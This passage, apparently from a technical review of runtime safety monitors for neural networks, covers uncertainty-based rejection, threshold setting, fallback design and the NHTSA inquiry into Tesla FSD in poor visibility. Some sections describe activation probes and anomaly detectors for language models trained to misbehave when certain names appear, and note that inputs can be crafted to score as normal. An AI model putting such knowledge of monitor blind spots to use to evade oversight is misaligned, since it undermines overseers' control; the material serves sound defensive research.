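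The method needs labelled images and a second network on the vehicle. The amount of data grows quickly with the number of conditions. Four conditions at five levels each would turn the same 4,110 images into about 2.6 million. The monitor also cannot be expected to recognise a problem that nobody simulated. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated haze and blur were spread evenly over each image, while real haze and blur are not.

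### Combining nine measures of uncertainty

In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) reviewed monitors that watch a network from outside. They concluded that no single monitor covers all the risks and recommended combining several.

SPROUT does this with a set of uncertainty measures and a small trained classifier that decides from their values whether to reject. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, chose nine measures, none of which needs access to the model's internals:

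- the share of input values outside their usual range
- 1 minus the highest softmax probability
- the entropy of the class probabilities
- the uncertainty of a simple statistical classifier on the same input
- agreement with one other classifier
- agreement with a group of other classifiers
- agreement with classifiers trained on different parts of the data
- the share of the nearest training examples to which the model gives the same class
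- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder.

The team trained the deciding classifier for tables of measurements on more than 13 million examples of right and wrong predictions, which came from running nine models on 26 datasets. This classifier receives only the uncertainty values, not the original input, so developers can reuse it for a new task, though they still have to fit most of the uncertainty measures to that task's data.

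SPROUT's results vary widely. On network-intrusion records, one model was wrong in 22.63% of cases. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of cases, including all the errors and almost no correct predictions. For an image network on photographs of food, it reduced accepted errors from 16.69% to 3.28% of all images. On photographs of flowers and facial expressions, it made little difference.

The deciding classifier relied mostly on second opinions from other classifiers. In the version for tables, measures based on these opinions accounted for about 87% of its reliance on its inputs, while the three measures of how familiar the input was accounted for about 5%. The familiarity measures probably contributed little because the test data came from the same sources as the data used to fit the measures, so few inputs were unfamiliar.

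With these second opinions, SPROUT takes four to five times as long as the model alone, and its image version runs five other networks alongside the monitored one. Khokhar and colleagues compared SPROUT with the unmonitored model, so their results do not show how much of the benefit a simple vote among the six networks would have provided.

### Activations in a language model

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of activations for every token at each layer. A text of 200 tokens produces 200 vectors at each layer, whereas many image classifiers produce just one near the output. A monitor has to combine, or *pool*, the 200 vectors into one score.

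McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, to find conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their monitor is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of activations. A simple probe multiplies each number in a token's vector by a learned weight and sums the results to score the token.

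The pooling method determines what the probe can miss. Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains a dangerous request of ten consecutive tokens that each score 6, while every other token scores −1. A second, harmless text has 20 tokens, where the word "emergency" scores 6 and the other 19 tokens score −1. Both texts have a mean of −0.65 and a maximum of 6, so neither method separates them. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens does, because it is 6 for the dangerous text and −0.3 for the harmless one.

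But in the team's tests, their version of this moving average, with a window of 40 tokens, did worse overall than methods that use every token. Using only the last token did consistently badly. The team finally chose an *attention probe*, which learns a second set of weights for how much each token counts.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The probe read activations from layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. On six other datasets, which included medical notes and conversations about mental health, its average AUROC was above 0.91. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the team removed ambiguous cases, so real conversations are likely to be harder to classify.

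The probe needs about a millionth of the computation of the larger language-model monitors, because the activations already exist. It can check every input and pass doubtful cases to a monitor that needs more computation. In one combination, sending a smaller Llama model only the 40% of texts with the least certain probe scores worked as well as sending it every text. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would operate improved it significantly. Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini, its family of language models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

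McKenzie and colleagues also found that the probe flagged a question about using "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and that humour could lower the score of a dangerous request. People can design inputs to score as normal on any of the detectors in this section.

### Detecting anomalies without labelled failures

A probe tests for one property that developers chose in advance, here high stakes, and does not show whether the model's answer is correct. Developers can fit an *anomaly detector* without examples of the problem. They fit it to activations from normal traffic, and it flags inputs whose activations differ from those.

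Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained both models to answer properly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. They fitted the detectors only to easy questions with four names from Alice's group, then tested them on hard questions and new names from both groups.

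With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Results varied widely between tasks, and no detector worked for every model and task. On addition, the best detectors separated the two kinds of behaviour perfectly in both models. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the average detector did no better than guessing, although Llama had clearly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

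A different distance formula would probably not have helped. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a 0.97 correlation with those of a detector based on nearby training examples. Detectors did somewhat better on average when developers also fitted them to unlabelled test traffic that contained the faulty behaviour, but a monitor has no such data the first time a problem occurs.

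The detectors also flagged correct answers. The faulty rule happens to give the right answer on some questions, and the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral recognised the Bob-like prompts about as well on those (0.83) as on questions where the rule fails (0.79). The detector was picking up a difference in how the model worked, whether or not the answer was wrong.

Labels help only if they match the problem. Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would recognise the faulty rules. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64, well below that of the anomaly detectors. Developers who can collect examples of a specific failure they fear have good reason to train a probe. For unforeseen failures, they have to rely on an anomaly detector and check whether it works on their own model and task.

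## Setting the threshold and testing whether the monitor helps

Most of the monitors described so far compute a score, and developers have to choose the threshold at which the monitor starts to reject. They need new data to choose it, because both the model and the monitor fit the data used to build them better than data they haven't seen. They then need another set of new data to test whether the monitor makes the system safer.

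### Choosing the threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled data into three parts: one to train the model and fit the monitor, one to set the threshold, and one for the final test. Keep all data from the same site or recording in the same part.
2. Decide how many inputs the monitor may reject, or how many errors it may accept.
3. Run the model and the monitor on the second part, and choose the threshold that meets this limit.
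4. Leave the threshold unchanged and test on the third part, both in normal conditions and with degraded inputs.

Images of the same runway are nearly alike, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images in the test set. Dario and colleagues therefore split their data by site, training their runway detector on 22 runways, validating it on 5 others and testing it on 79 more.

Their input monitor's rejection rate can rise at new sites. When the monitor is set to cut 1% from each end of its four property distributions, it should reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. It rejected 19.1% of images from the test runways, though some of the excess may come from images taken outside the landing cone.

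A limit on rejections is easy to apply because developers don't need to know which outputs are wrong. With 2,000 held-back images and a limit of 1%, they set the threshold so that only the 20 most unusual images exceed it. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) aimed for 1% in this way on EEG data (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), and their monitor rejected 1.5% of the data from new participants. However, this limit does not control how many wrong outputs the monitor accepts.

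To limit accepted errors, developers need to know which held-back outputs are wrong. They start with a strict threshold and relax it until the share of accepted errors reaches the limit. A low limit requires a lot of data. If the monitor accepts an error on a share p of all inputs, the chance of accepting none in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To support a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to process about 3,000 independent inputs without accepting an error. Thirty images from each of 100 runways provide weaker evidence than 3,000 independent images, because a detector that fails on one image of a runway will probably fail on others.

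Developers can also derive the threshold from the losses caused by accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones. Suppose p is now the probability that an output is right, a is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and b is the loss from rejecting a right one. Accepting the output has an expected loss of (1 − p)a and rejecting it has an expected loss of pb, so the monitor should reject when p < a/(a + b). Bomatter and Gouk used held-back data to convert softmax confidence into such a probability and rejected outputs below 60%. That threshold suits a task in which accepting a wrong output is 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 99%.

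### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Let the test contain n inputs, where yᵢ is the correct output for input xᵢ, f(xᵢ) is the model's output, and m(xᵢ) is 1 if the monitor rejects and 0 if it accepts. The three measures are:

safety gain = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n

residual hazard = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 0) / n

availability cost = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n

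Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of inputs rejected. The error rate among accepted outputs is therefore

residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost)

For an object detector, developers first have to decide what counts as an error. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that an image may contain several objects and that the detector may find only part of one. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that matched no runway. For a match, they required an overlap of at least 70% between the drawn box and the true one, while the air-taxi test required 50%.

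### The runway test

The 2,212 test images are synthetic, and each shows one runway. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them, or about 447 images. The table gives the published results for each combination of monitors, and the last two columns follow from them:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
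| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| Conditions and activations | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| Input and activations | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
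| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors stopped about 215 errors, nearly half the total, but let 232 through and discarded 688 correct outputs. Outputs that passed all three monitors were still wrong 17.7% of the time, only slightly less than the 20.2% without any monitor.

### Comparison with random rejection

Rejecting 40.8% of the runway images at random would stop about the same share of the errors, or 182. The three monitors stopped 33 more. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the images come from only 79 runways.

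The activation monitor contributed most of the advantage. Alone, it caught about 88 errors, while random rejection at the same rate would have caught 47. The input monitor alone caught 91, against 85 for random rejection. Adding it to the other two monitors meant rejecting a further 13.1% of all images, and about 17.6% of these were errors. The images that the other two had accepted had the same error rate, so adding the input monitor was no better than rejecting more of those images at random.

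Dario and colleagues take it as evidence that the monitors complement one another that their separate gains nearly add up when they are combined, but the gains of random monitors would also nearly add up. Three independent random monitors with the same rejection rates as the real ones would together reject 42.5% of images, and their combined safety gain would be 85% of the sum of their separate gains, compared with 76% for the real monitors.

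In an experiment that Guerin and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 images, some with altered brightness, a monitor that used the classifier's own features caught no more errors than random rejection would. It rejected 22.8% of the images and caught 22.8% of the errors. Without this comparison, its safety gain of 0.074 would look useful.

### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues also applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels. They left the recorded position of the aircraft unchanged, so this experiment tests only the input and activation monitors. These are some of the results for the input monitor:

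| Corruption | Detector wrong | Images rejected | Errors caught | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 40.0% | 37% | 0.153 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 94.7% | 96% | 0.012 |
| Frosted blur, mild | 27.2% | 19.6% | 19% | 0.220 |

Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel. Under the mildest noise, the monitor accepted no errors, but it accepted only about four images in total, so it was barely more useful than rejecting every image.

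In each row, the share of errors caught is close to the share of images rejected. The monitor can detect noise in an image, but it can't predict which noisy images the detector will fail on. It still helps when good and bad conditions are mixed. If half the images were normal and half had strong noise, it would reject 60% of them and catch 84% of the errors. If only 1% had strong noise, it would reject 20% and catch 23%. Developers therefore need to report results for normal and degraded inputs separately, or weight them by how often each type of input occurs in operation.

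Under strong noise, the activation monitor did worse than random rejection. It rejected 13.2% of images but caught only 6% of the errors. This monitor examines the activations behind each box the detector draws, so it probably has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway altogether.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images, which are rare in practice. But they conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too much of the time for safety-critical applications.

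### Effects on a whole journey

Counting images treats every error as equally dangerous and every false alarm as equally costly. Guerin and colleagues note that reading a 30 limit as 20 is less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit. Their general definitions therefore compare what happens to the system afterwards:

safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor)

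availability cost = average of (mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it)

They tested this in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car should brake. The monitor checks the image's contrast and looks for boxes that appear suddenly. The team ran 53 simulations, many with faults such as smoke or sun flare, and evaluated the same monitor in two ways:

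| Basis | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors on individual images with little downside, but over whole drives it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Any alarm in the simulation stopped the car for the rest of the run, so an early false alarm eliminated most of the driving. A car that could start again after an alarm would lose less time.

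False alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. If the monitor rejects a safe landing place, the drone may have only worse ones left. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured on the places it checked, but 0.108 when measured on where the drone would finally land.

### Errors or unfamiliar inputs

Many published tests of monitors mix familiar images with images from another source and measure how well the monitor separates the two, without taking the model's errors into account. Guérin and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is the wrong test. Separating the two sources was meant as a substitute for catching errors, but researchers can measure errors directly, since they have the labels and can run the model. Errors are also better defined than unfamiliarity, because even ordinary test images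 differ enough from the training images that the network has to extrapolate.

Their experiments showed that the choice of test affects which monitor looks best. Besides simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, the team compared six real monitors on the same 54 combinations of dataset and network. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the model's errors, but it did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. These comparisons do not address how to choose a threshold, because the team gave each score the threshold that best balanced errors caught against false alarms.

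The argument also affects how developers should fit a monitor. If a monitor is meant to recognise errors, training images that the model misclassified are poor examples of normal operation. When the team left those images out, the box monitor caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%, and the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at 68%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's features and outputs are unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, though they accept that this can be a sensible goal. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which gave it no reason to learn how cats differ from dogs, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely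 better than guessing.

Output scores can also mislead because a network may be unsure how to classify a familiar photograph showing several objects, yet have no such difficulty with an unfamiliar texture. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, monitors using output scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

The two criticisms lead to different judgments of the same rejection. Suppose the monitor rejects a familiar photograph that the network was unsure about and misclassified. Li and colleagues would count this as a false alarm because the photograph is familiar, while Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success because the network was wrong. A score can therefore be bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs and still be useful in a safety monitor.

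Bomatter and Gouk tested two detectors on EEG data and found that one was better at detecting unfamiliar data and the other at predicting errors on familiar data. Their network classifies two-second segments as normal or abnormal. To create unfamiliar data, they changed the sampling rate from 100 to 200 measurements a second, which makes the network's input smoother. Softmax confidence failed to detect the change, with an AUROC of 0.383, but it helped predict which familiar segments the network would get wrong. The second detector, Signal in the Noise, uses a network trained without labels to convert each segment into what should be random noise, then checks whether the result has the expected statistics. It detected the change with an AUROC of 0.989 but was little help in predicting errors on most familiar segments.

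| Rejection by | Familiar data: accepted | Familiar data: accuracy | Half altered: accepted | Half altered: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Bomatter and Gouk present their results as support for Li and colleagues, but Li and colleagues are also sceptical about models of the training data. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar numbers follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A monitor that scores each number by its true density among the familiar ones has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left reaches 0.92, because it ranks the numbers by size. The EEG data show that this concern is justified for plain density. When the team removed all but the slowest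 parts of the signal, density had an AUROC of 0.016, meaning that it rated nearly every altered segment as more familiar than the originals. Signal in the Noise, which Bomatter and Gouk helped to develop, reached 0.990.

Other work also treats the two tasks as separate. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting failures. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes an earlier robot system that combined both kinds of score and did better on most tasks than either kind alone. The robot system raised an alarm only if both scores were too high, while the EEG system rejected a segment if either check failed. Requiring both scores to be high reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

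Developers still have a good reason to reject unfamiliar inputs even when nobody has shown that the model fails on them, because a test of the model's errors covers only the conditions in the test set. If an aircraft meets other conditions, they have no measured error rate to rely on. Dario and colleagues justify their input monitor as a precaution for such cases. Three of the four people who made the 2022 argument also co-wrote the runway study, and they had already recommended including unfamiliar images when testing for errors.

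The precaution is harder to justify once developers have measured the model's accuracy in a given condition. In mild fog, the runway detector was wrong on 24.2% of images, not much more than the 20.2% in normal conditions, but the input monitor rejected twice as many images. Li and colleagues argue that a model should handle such mild changes. They also warn that training a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images can make it worse at handling them. In their test, this training reduced accuracy on altered images by more than ten percentage points.

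### How training the model changes the monitor

A monitor that reads the model's activations or outputs depends on how well the model was trained. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in three ways each. The basic version used the images as they were. The second also used randomly altered copies, and the third additionally varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The team then measured how well softmax confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes:

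| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Inputs accepted at original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, basic | 86.1% | 0.805 | 50.4% |
| VGG16, altered copies | 91.2% | 0.845 | 45.4% |
| VGG16, altered copies and varied rate | 92.0% | 0.814 | 46.0% |
| DenseNet, basic | 89.8% | 0.824 | 46.6% |
| DenseNet, altered copies | 93.1% | 0.848 | 41.5% |
| DenseNet, altered copies and varied rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 41.8% |

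Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the monitor improves almost in proportion to the network. The AUROC values mostly support this, although VGG16's AUROC fell in its last version while its accuracy rose.

The last column shows what share of the mixed images the system can accept while keeping the accepted outputs as accurate as the network was on CIFAR-10 alone. This share, however, fell for both networks as training improved. A more accurate network raises the required accuracy, so the monitor has to reject more images to reach it.

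Because AUROC summarises all thresholds, it can also hide a failure at the threshold developers want to use. OpenMax is a monitor that compares a network's outputs with those typical of each class. On the last version of DenseNet, it had an AUROC of 0.860 but caught none of the unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On the previous version, it caught 39% at that rate. One possible cause is that many images shared the same extreme score, so no threshold could separate them.

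Developers therefore have to refit such a monitor, set its threshold again and repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model. Guerin and colleagues likewise warn that their measures apply only to a particular model and its conditions of use.

### Shifts that nobody chose

A monitor that does well on the corruptions it was tested on may still fail completely on others, because it cannot detect a change that leaves its score the same. Turning an image upside down, for example, does not alter its brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. If a technician mounted the camera upside down, the runway system's input monitor would accept as many images as before, and tests with fog or noise would not have revealed this problem.

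*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a monitor's performance can vary with the network and the test images. The experiment tested ODIN, a monitor that slightly alters each image and then examines softmax confidence. On a VGG16 network, ODIN separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.88. For pure random noise, the AUROC was 0.055, so ODIN nearly always rated the noise as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images. With DenseNet, the AUROC for the same noise was 0.95. Testing VGG16 only on house numbers, or testing the noise only on DenseNet, would not have revealed the problem.

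Li and colleagues offer one explanation for such reversals. They used examples from an unfamiliar dataset to find the network features that best distinguished it from familiar images. Using only those features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but features chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Giving a classifier an extra class for "anything else" has the same limitation. When they trained that class on cups and skyscrapers, the classifier assigned bottles and cans to it, but not hamsters and mice.

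Sometimes the features contain no information that a detector can use. *MOOD* (2026) examined detectors for models that predict the properties of materials. On two of five tasks, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the shift found a weak signal that ordinary detectors missed. On the other three, it did no better than guessing, so a better formula applied to the same features would probably not help.

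Testing more corruptions provides only limited reassurance. If a monitor passed in 15 conditions drawn at random from all those the system will meet, developers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail in fewer than about 18% of conditions. The runway test has 15 corrupted versions, but these are five corruptions at three levels each, and the researchers picked the five by hand. Developers can get a rough idea of how a monitor handles unexpected conditions by keeping one type of corruption out of all design and threshold decisions and using it only in the final test, though the result applies only to that type.

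## What the system does after a rejection

If the monitor on an air taxi rejects the person detector's output during the approach, the autopilot has no valid information about whether anyone is standing on the pad, and the aircraft is still descending. A rejection makes the system safer only if a suitable response follows. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors do not investigate the response.

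### Choosing a fallback

The least disruptive response is to drop the output and wait for the next one. At 15 images a second, the next image arrives after 0.07 s, and in that time an aircraft flying at 10 m/s covers 0.7 m. Until then, the system can keep using the last accepted output. This works for a flash of sunlight, but not if the following images are just as bad.

If a disturbance lasts longer, the system can switch to another sensor. A second camera can replace one with a dirty lens, but dense fog would blind both, so the backup would have to be a different kind of sensor, such as radar. Software can also try to repair the image by removing haze or water drops, but it is usually another neural network and can fail too. Neither approach helps with a new kind of object, so Ferreira and colleagues advise against responding to novelty in ways that depend on getting a better prediction.

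Sometimes the system can keep running at a lower speed or with a less specific output. A car can slow down in haze, which shortens its braking distance. A classifier that can't distinguish a car from a truck could report "vehicle", which is enough for keeping a safe distance.

A person can handle situations that no simple fallback covers, but needs time to notice the warning, understand what is happening and act. Ferreira and colleagues consider handing over control hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. Stopping avoids that delay, but emergency braking on a motorway may cause a collision.

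The right response to a rejection depends mainly on whether the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without harming anyone, and on how quickly it can get there. A taxiing aircraft can stop within a few metres. An air taxi can hover, but only while its battery lasts. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has to cross other lanes to reach the hard shoulder, which requires working perception. This is the hardest case because the fallback depends on the same kind of information that the monitor has just rejected. Ferreira and colleagues note that simple controllers without machine learning are hard to design for such systems.

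### The runtime assurance architecture

ASTM F3269 is a standard for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to assure by the usual methods. Its architecture has four parts:

- The *complex function*, such as a neural network, does the work in normal operation.
- The *safety monitor* checks whether the complex function is leading the aircraft towards an unsafe state.
- The *recovery function* is simpler and keeps the aircraft safe, usually with lower performance.
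- The *switch* passes on the output of the complex function until the monitor detects a violation, then changes to the recovery function.

Engineers can use a complex function they cannot prove safe, provided they can show that the other three parts work.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) adapts this architecture to an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the direction it is pointing from camera images, and a simple controller steers accordingly. The monitor checks the signals either once or ten times a second, so an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 5 m or 0.5 m between checks.

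The fallbacks range from dead reckoning to stopping and calling a remote operator. Dead reckoning estimates the current position from the last known one and the aircraft's speed and direction since then. Its errors add up, so it can only be used for a short time.

Some faults don't justify a switch. He and colleagues simulated dirt on the lens as a black square and moved it around the image. In many places it did no harm, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the steering fail. Their monitor therefore checks the dirt's position against a map of the risky regions, which avoids the false alarms that would result from rejecting every image with a spot of a certain size. The map depends on how the network was trained, so developers would have to redraw it after retraining.

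Most applications of the standard concern functions that control the aircraft, where a monitor can often recognise a dangerous command directly, such as one to bank by 80 degrees. But a person detector's report that the pad is empty looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so Torens and colleagues extended the architecture to check the network's inputs.

### Where to warn and where to switch

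The switch has to act while the recovery function can still prevent harm. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at speed v and can slow down at a rate a, and the monitor and switch take a time tₛ to respond. Automatic braking must then begin its response at a distance of at least

d_switch = v·tₛ + v²/(2a)

If the driver is to have a chance to brake first, the warning has to come earlier by the distance the car covers in the driver's reaction time t_d:

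d_warn = d_switch + v·t_d

With a = 5 m/s², tₛ = 0.2 s and t_d = 3 s, the switching boundary at 10 m/s is 12 m from the obstacle and the warning boundary is 42 m away. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the distances are 96 m and 186 m.

ASTM F3269 gives only general guidance on these boundaries. Torens and colleagues point out that developers have to work out where the boundaries lie and when and how to switch. The article explaining the standard recommends reducing functions gradually, so that a pilot has some sign that a function's performance is declining before losing it.

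### Delays and separate thresholds

When a system is close to a boundary, its monitor can switch between accepting and rejecting several times a second, which engineers call *chattering*. Suppose a drone hovers at 50 m, the upper limit for its person detector, and its measured height fluctuates by half a metre. If the autopilot aborts the landing at each rejection and resumes it at each acceptance, the drone will keep changing course.

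One remedy is to respond only after several rejections in a row. At 15 images a second, if a fault begins just after one image is taken, the third affected image arrives 0.2 s later. Requiring three rejections thus delays the response by up to about 0.2 s, or 2 m of travel at 10 m/s.

In return, the system reacts to far fewer false alarms. If the monitor wrongly rejects 2% of images at random, a system that responds to every rejection reacts about every three seconds, while one that waits for three rejections in a row reacts about every 2.4 hours. The real benefit is smaller, because consecutive images look alike and false alarms tend to come in groups.

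The delay is also longer if the monitor recognises only some of the bad images. If it has a 50% chance of rejecting each one, it needs 14 images on average to reach three rejections in a row. That takes almost a second, during which the aircraft covers about 9 m. Counting rejections within a period avoids restarting the count after each acceptance. He et al. give an example of each kind of rule. One tolerates out-of-range outputs that last less than two seconds, and the other allows no more than three such episodes in 20 seconds.

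The other remedy is to use separate thresholds for leaving and resuming normal operation, known as *hysteresis*. The drone's monitor could reject above 50 m and accept again only below 47 m, so fluctuations of half a metre would no longer make it switch back and forth. He and colleagues apply the same idea to the heading of their taxiing aircraft. Once the heading is more than 10 degrees off, the error has to fall to 8 degrees or less to count as corrected. If this takes more than ten seconds, the monitor raises an alarm.

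Developers can combine the two remedies and make the system quick to reject but slow to accept again. They can also discard each rejected output immediately and apply the delay only to the larger decision, such as whether to abort the landing.

EASA's guidance describes disabling the machine-learning component and switching to a recovery system. Torens and colleagues ask whether the component could then be reactivated or whether a single violation rules it out for good. If it is ruled out for good and the aircraft needs it for its mission, one false alarm could end the mission. Developers would then need a more reliable component, a fallback that performs nearly as well, or a narrower range of permitted conditions.

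### The air taxi's light and counter

In the air-taxi demonstrator, the pilot decides whether to abort after a rejection. The safety switch accepts a detection only if both the operating conditions and the image pass their checks. In the design of Torens and colleagues, a warning light comes on when the monitor filters out an image, and a counter shows how many images it has filtered out in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot also sees the camera image and can look for people in it before deciding.

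At 15 images a second, the 30-second count covers 450 images. A count of 45 could mean one image in ten was bad throughout, or that the camera has been useless for the last three seconds. The light helps the pilot tell these apart, since it would flicker in the first case and stay on in the second.

This arrangement suits a hovering aircraft whose pilot has time to look at a screen. Torens and colleagues also describe a system that aborts the landing automatically, with or without a pilot override.

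### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives the car under the driver's supervision. Four reported crashes in reduced visibility had prompted NHTSA to examine whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond properly.

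According to Just Auto, Tesla began replacing its combined cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. As part of that change, it introduced a system to detect when the camera images become too poor. This system acts as the monitor, with the driver as the fallback.

NHTSA later upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, which is often the last stage before a recall. The analysis opened on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026) and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It focuses on whether FSD can detect its own degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

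Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as sun glare, fog and dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. One of the nine incidents killed a pedestrian.

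A late alert is of little use, as the distances calculated above show. If fog hides everything beyond 100 m, a car travelling at 30 m/s first detects an obstacle when automatic braking has 4 m to spare. The driver would have needed a warning 86 m earlier. The system therefore has to warn the driver in response to the fog itself, before it detects an obstacle.

Tesla updated the detection system after the fatal crash. The company's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. The number of crashes does not show how often the system works, since a warning that prevents a crash leaves no crash report. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

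In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for more information on FSD's potential failure to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and that NHTSA wants to see every study and internal justification for the change. A driver who is watching the road, as the system requires, could easily take longer to notice a silent yellow message.

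### Reacting to a predicted violation

An unfamiliar input, such as fog, does not always lead to danger. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes raising an alarm only when the system is about to break a safety rule.

They first illustrate the difference with a simulated cart, which a small neural network pushes left or right to balance a pole. The system is safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of its starting point for 20 time steps. The team varied gravity and the length and mass of the pole. In many settings the movements became very unlike those in training, but the network still kept the pole up, so a monitor that rejected unfamiliar movements would have stopped a working system.

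For a car, the proposed monitor works as follows:

1. Predict the car's next five positions from its last five.
2. Find the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtract the required safety distance. If the car will come within 0.45 m of a wall and must keep 0.30 m away, the result is 0.15 m.
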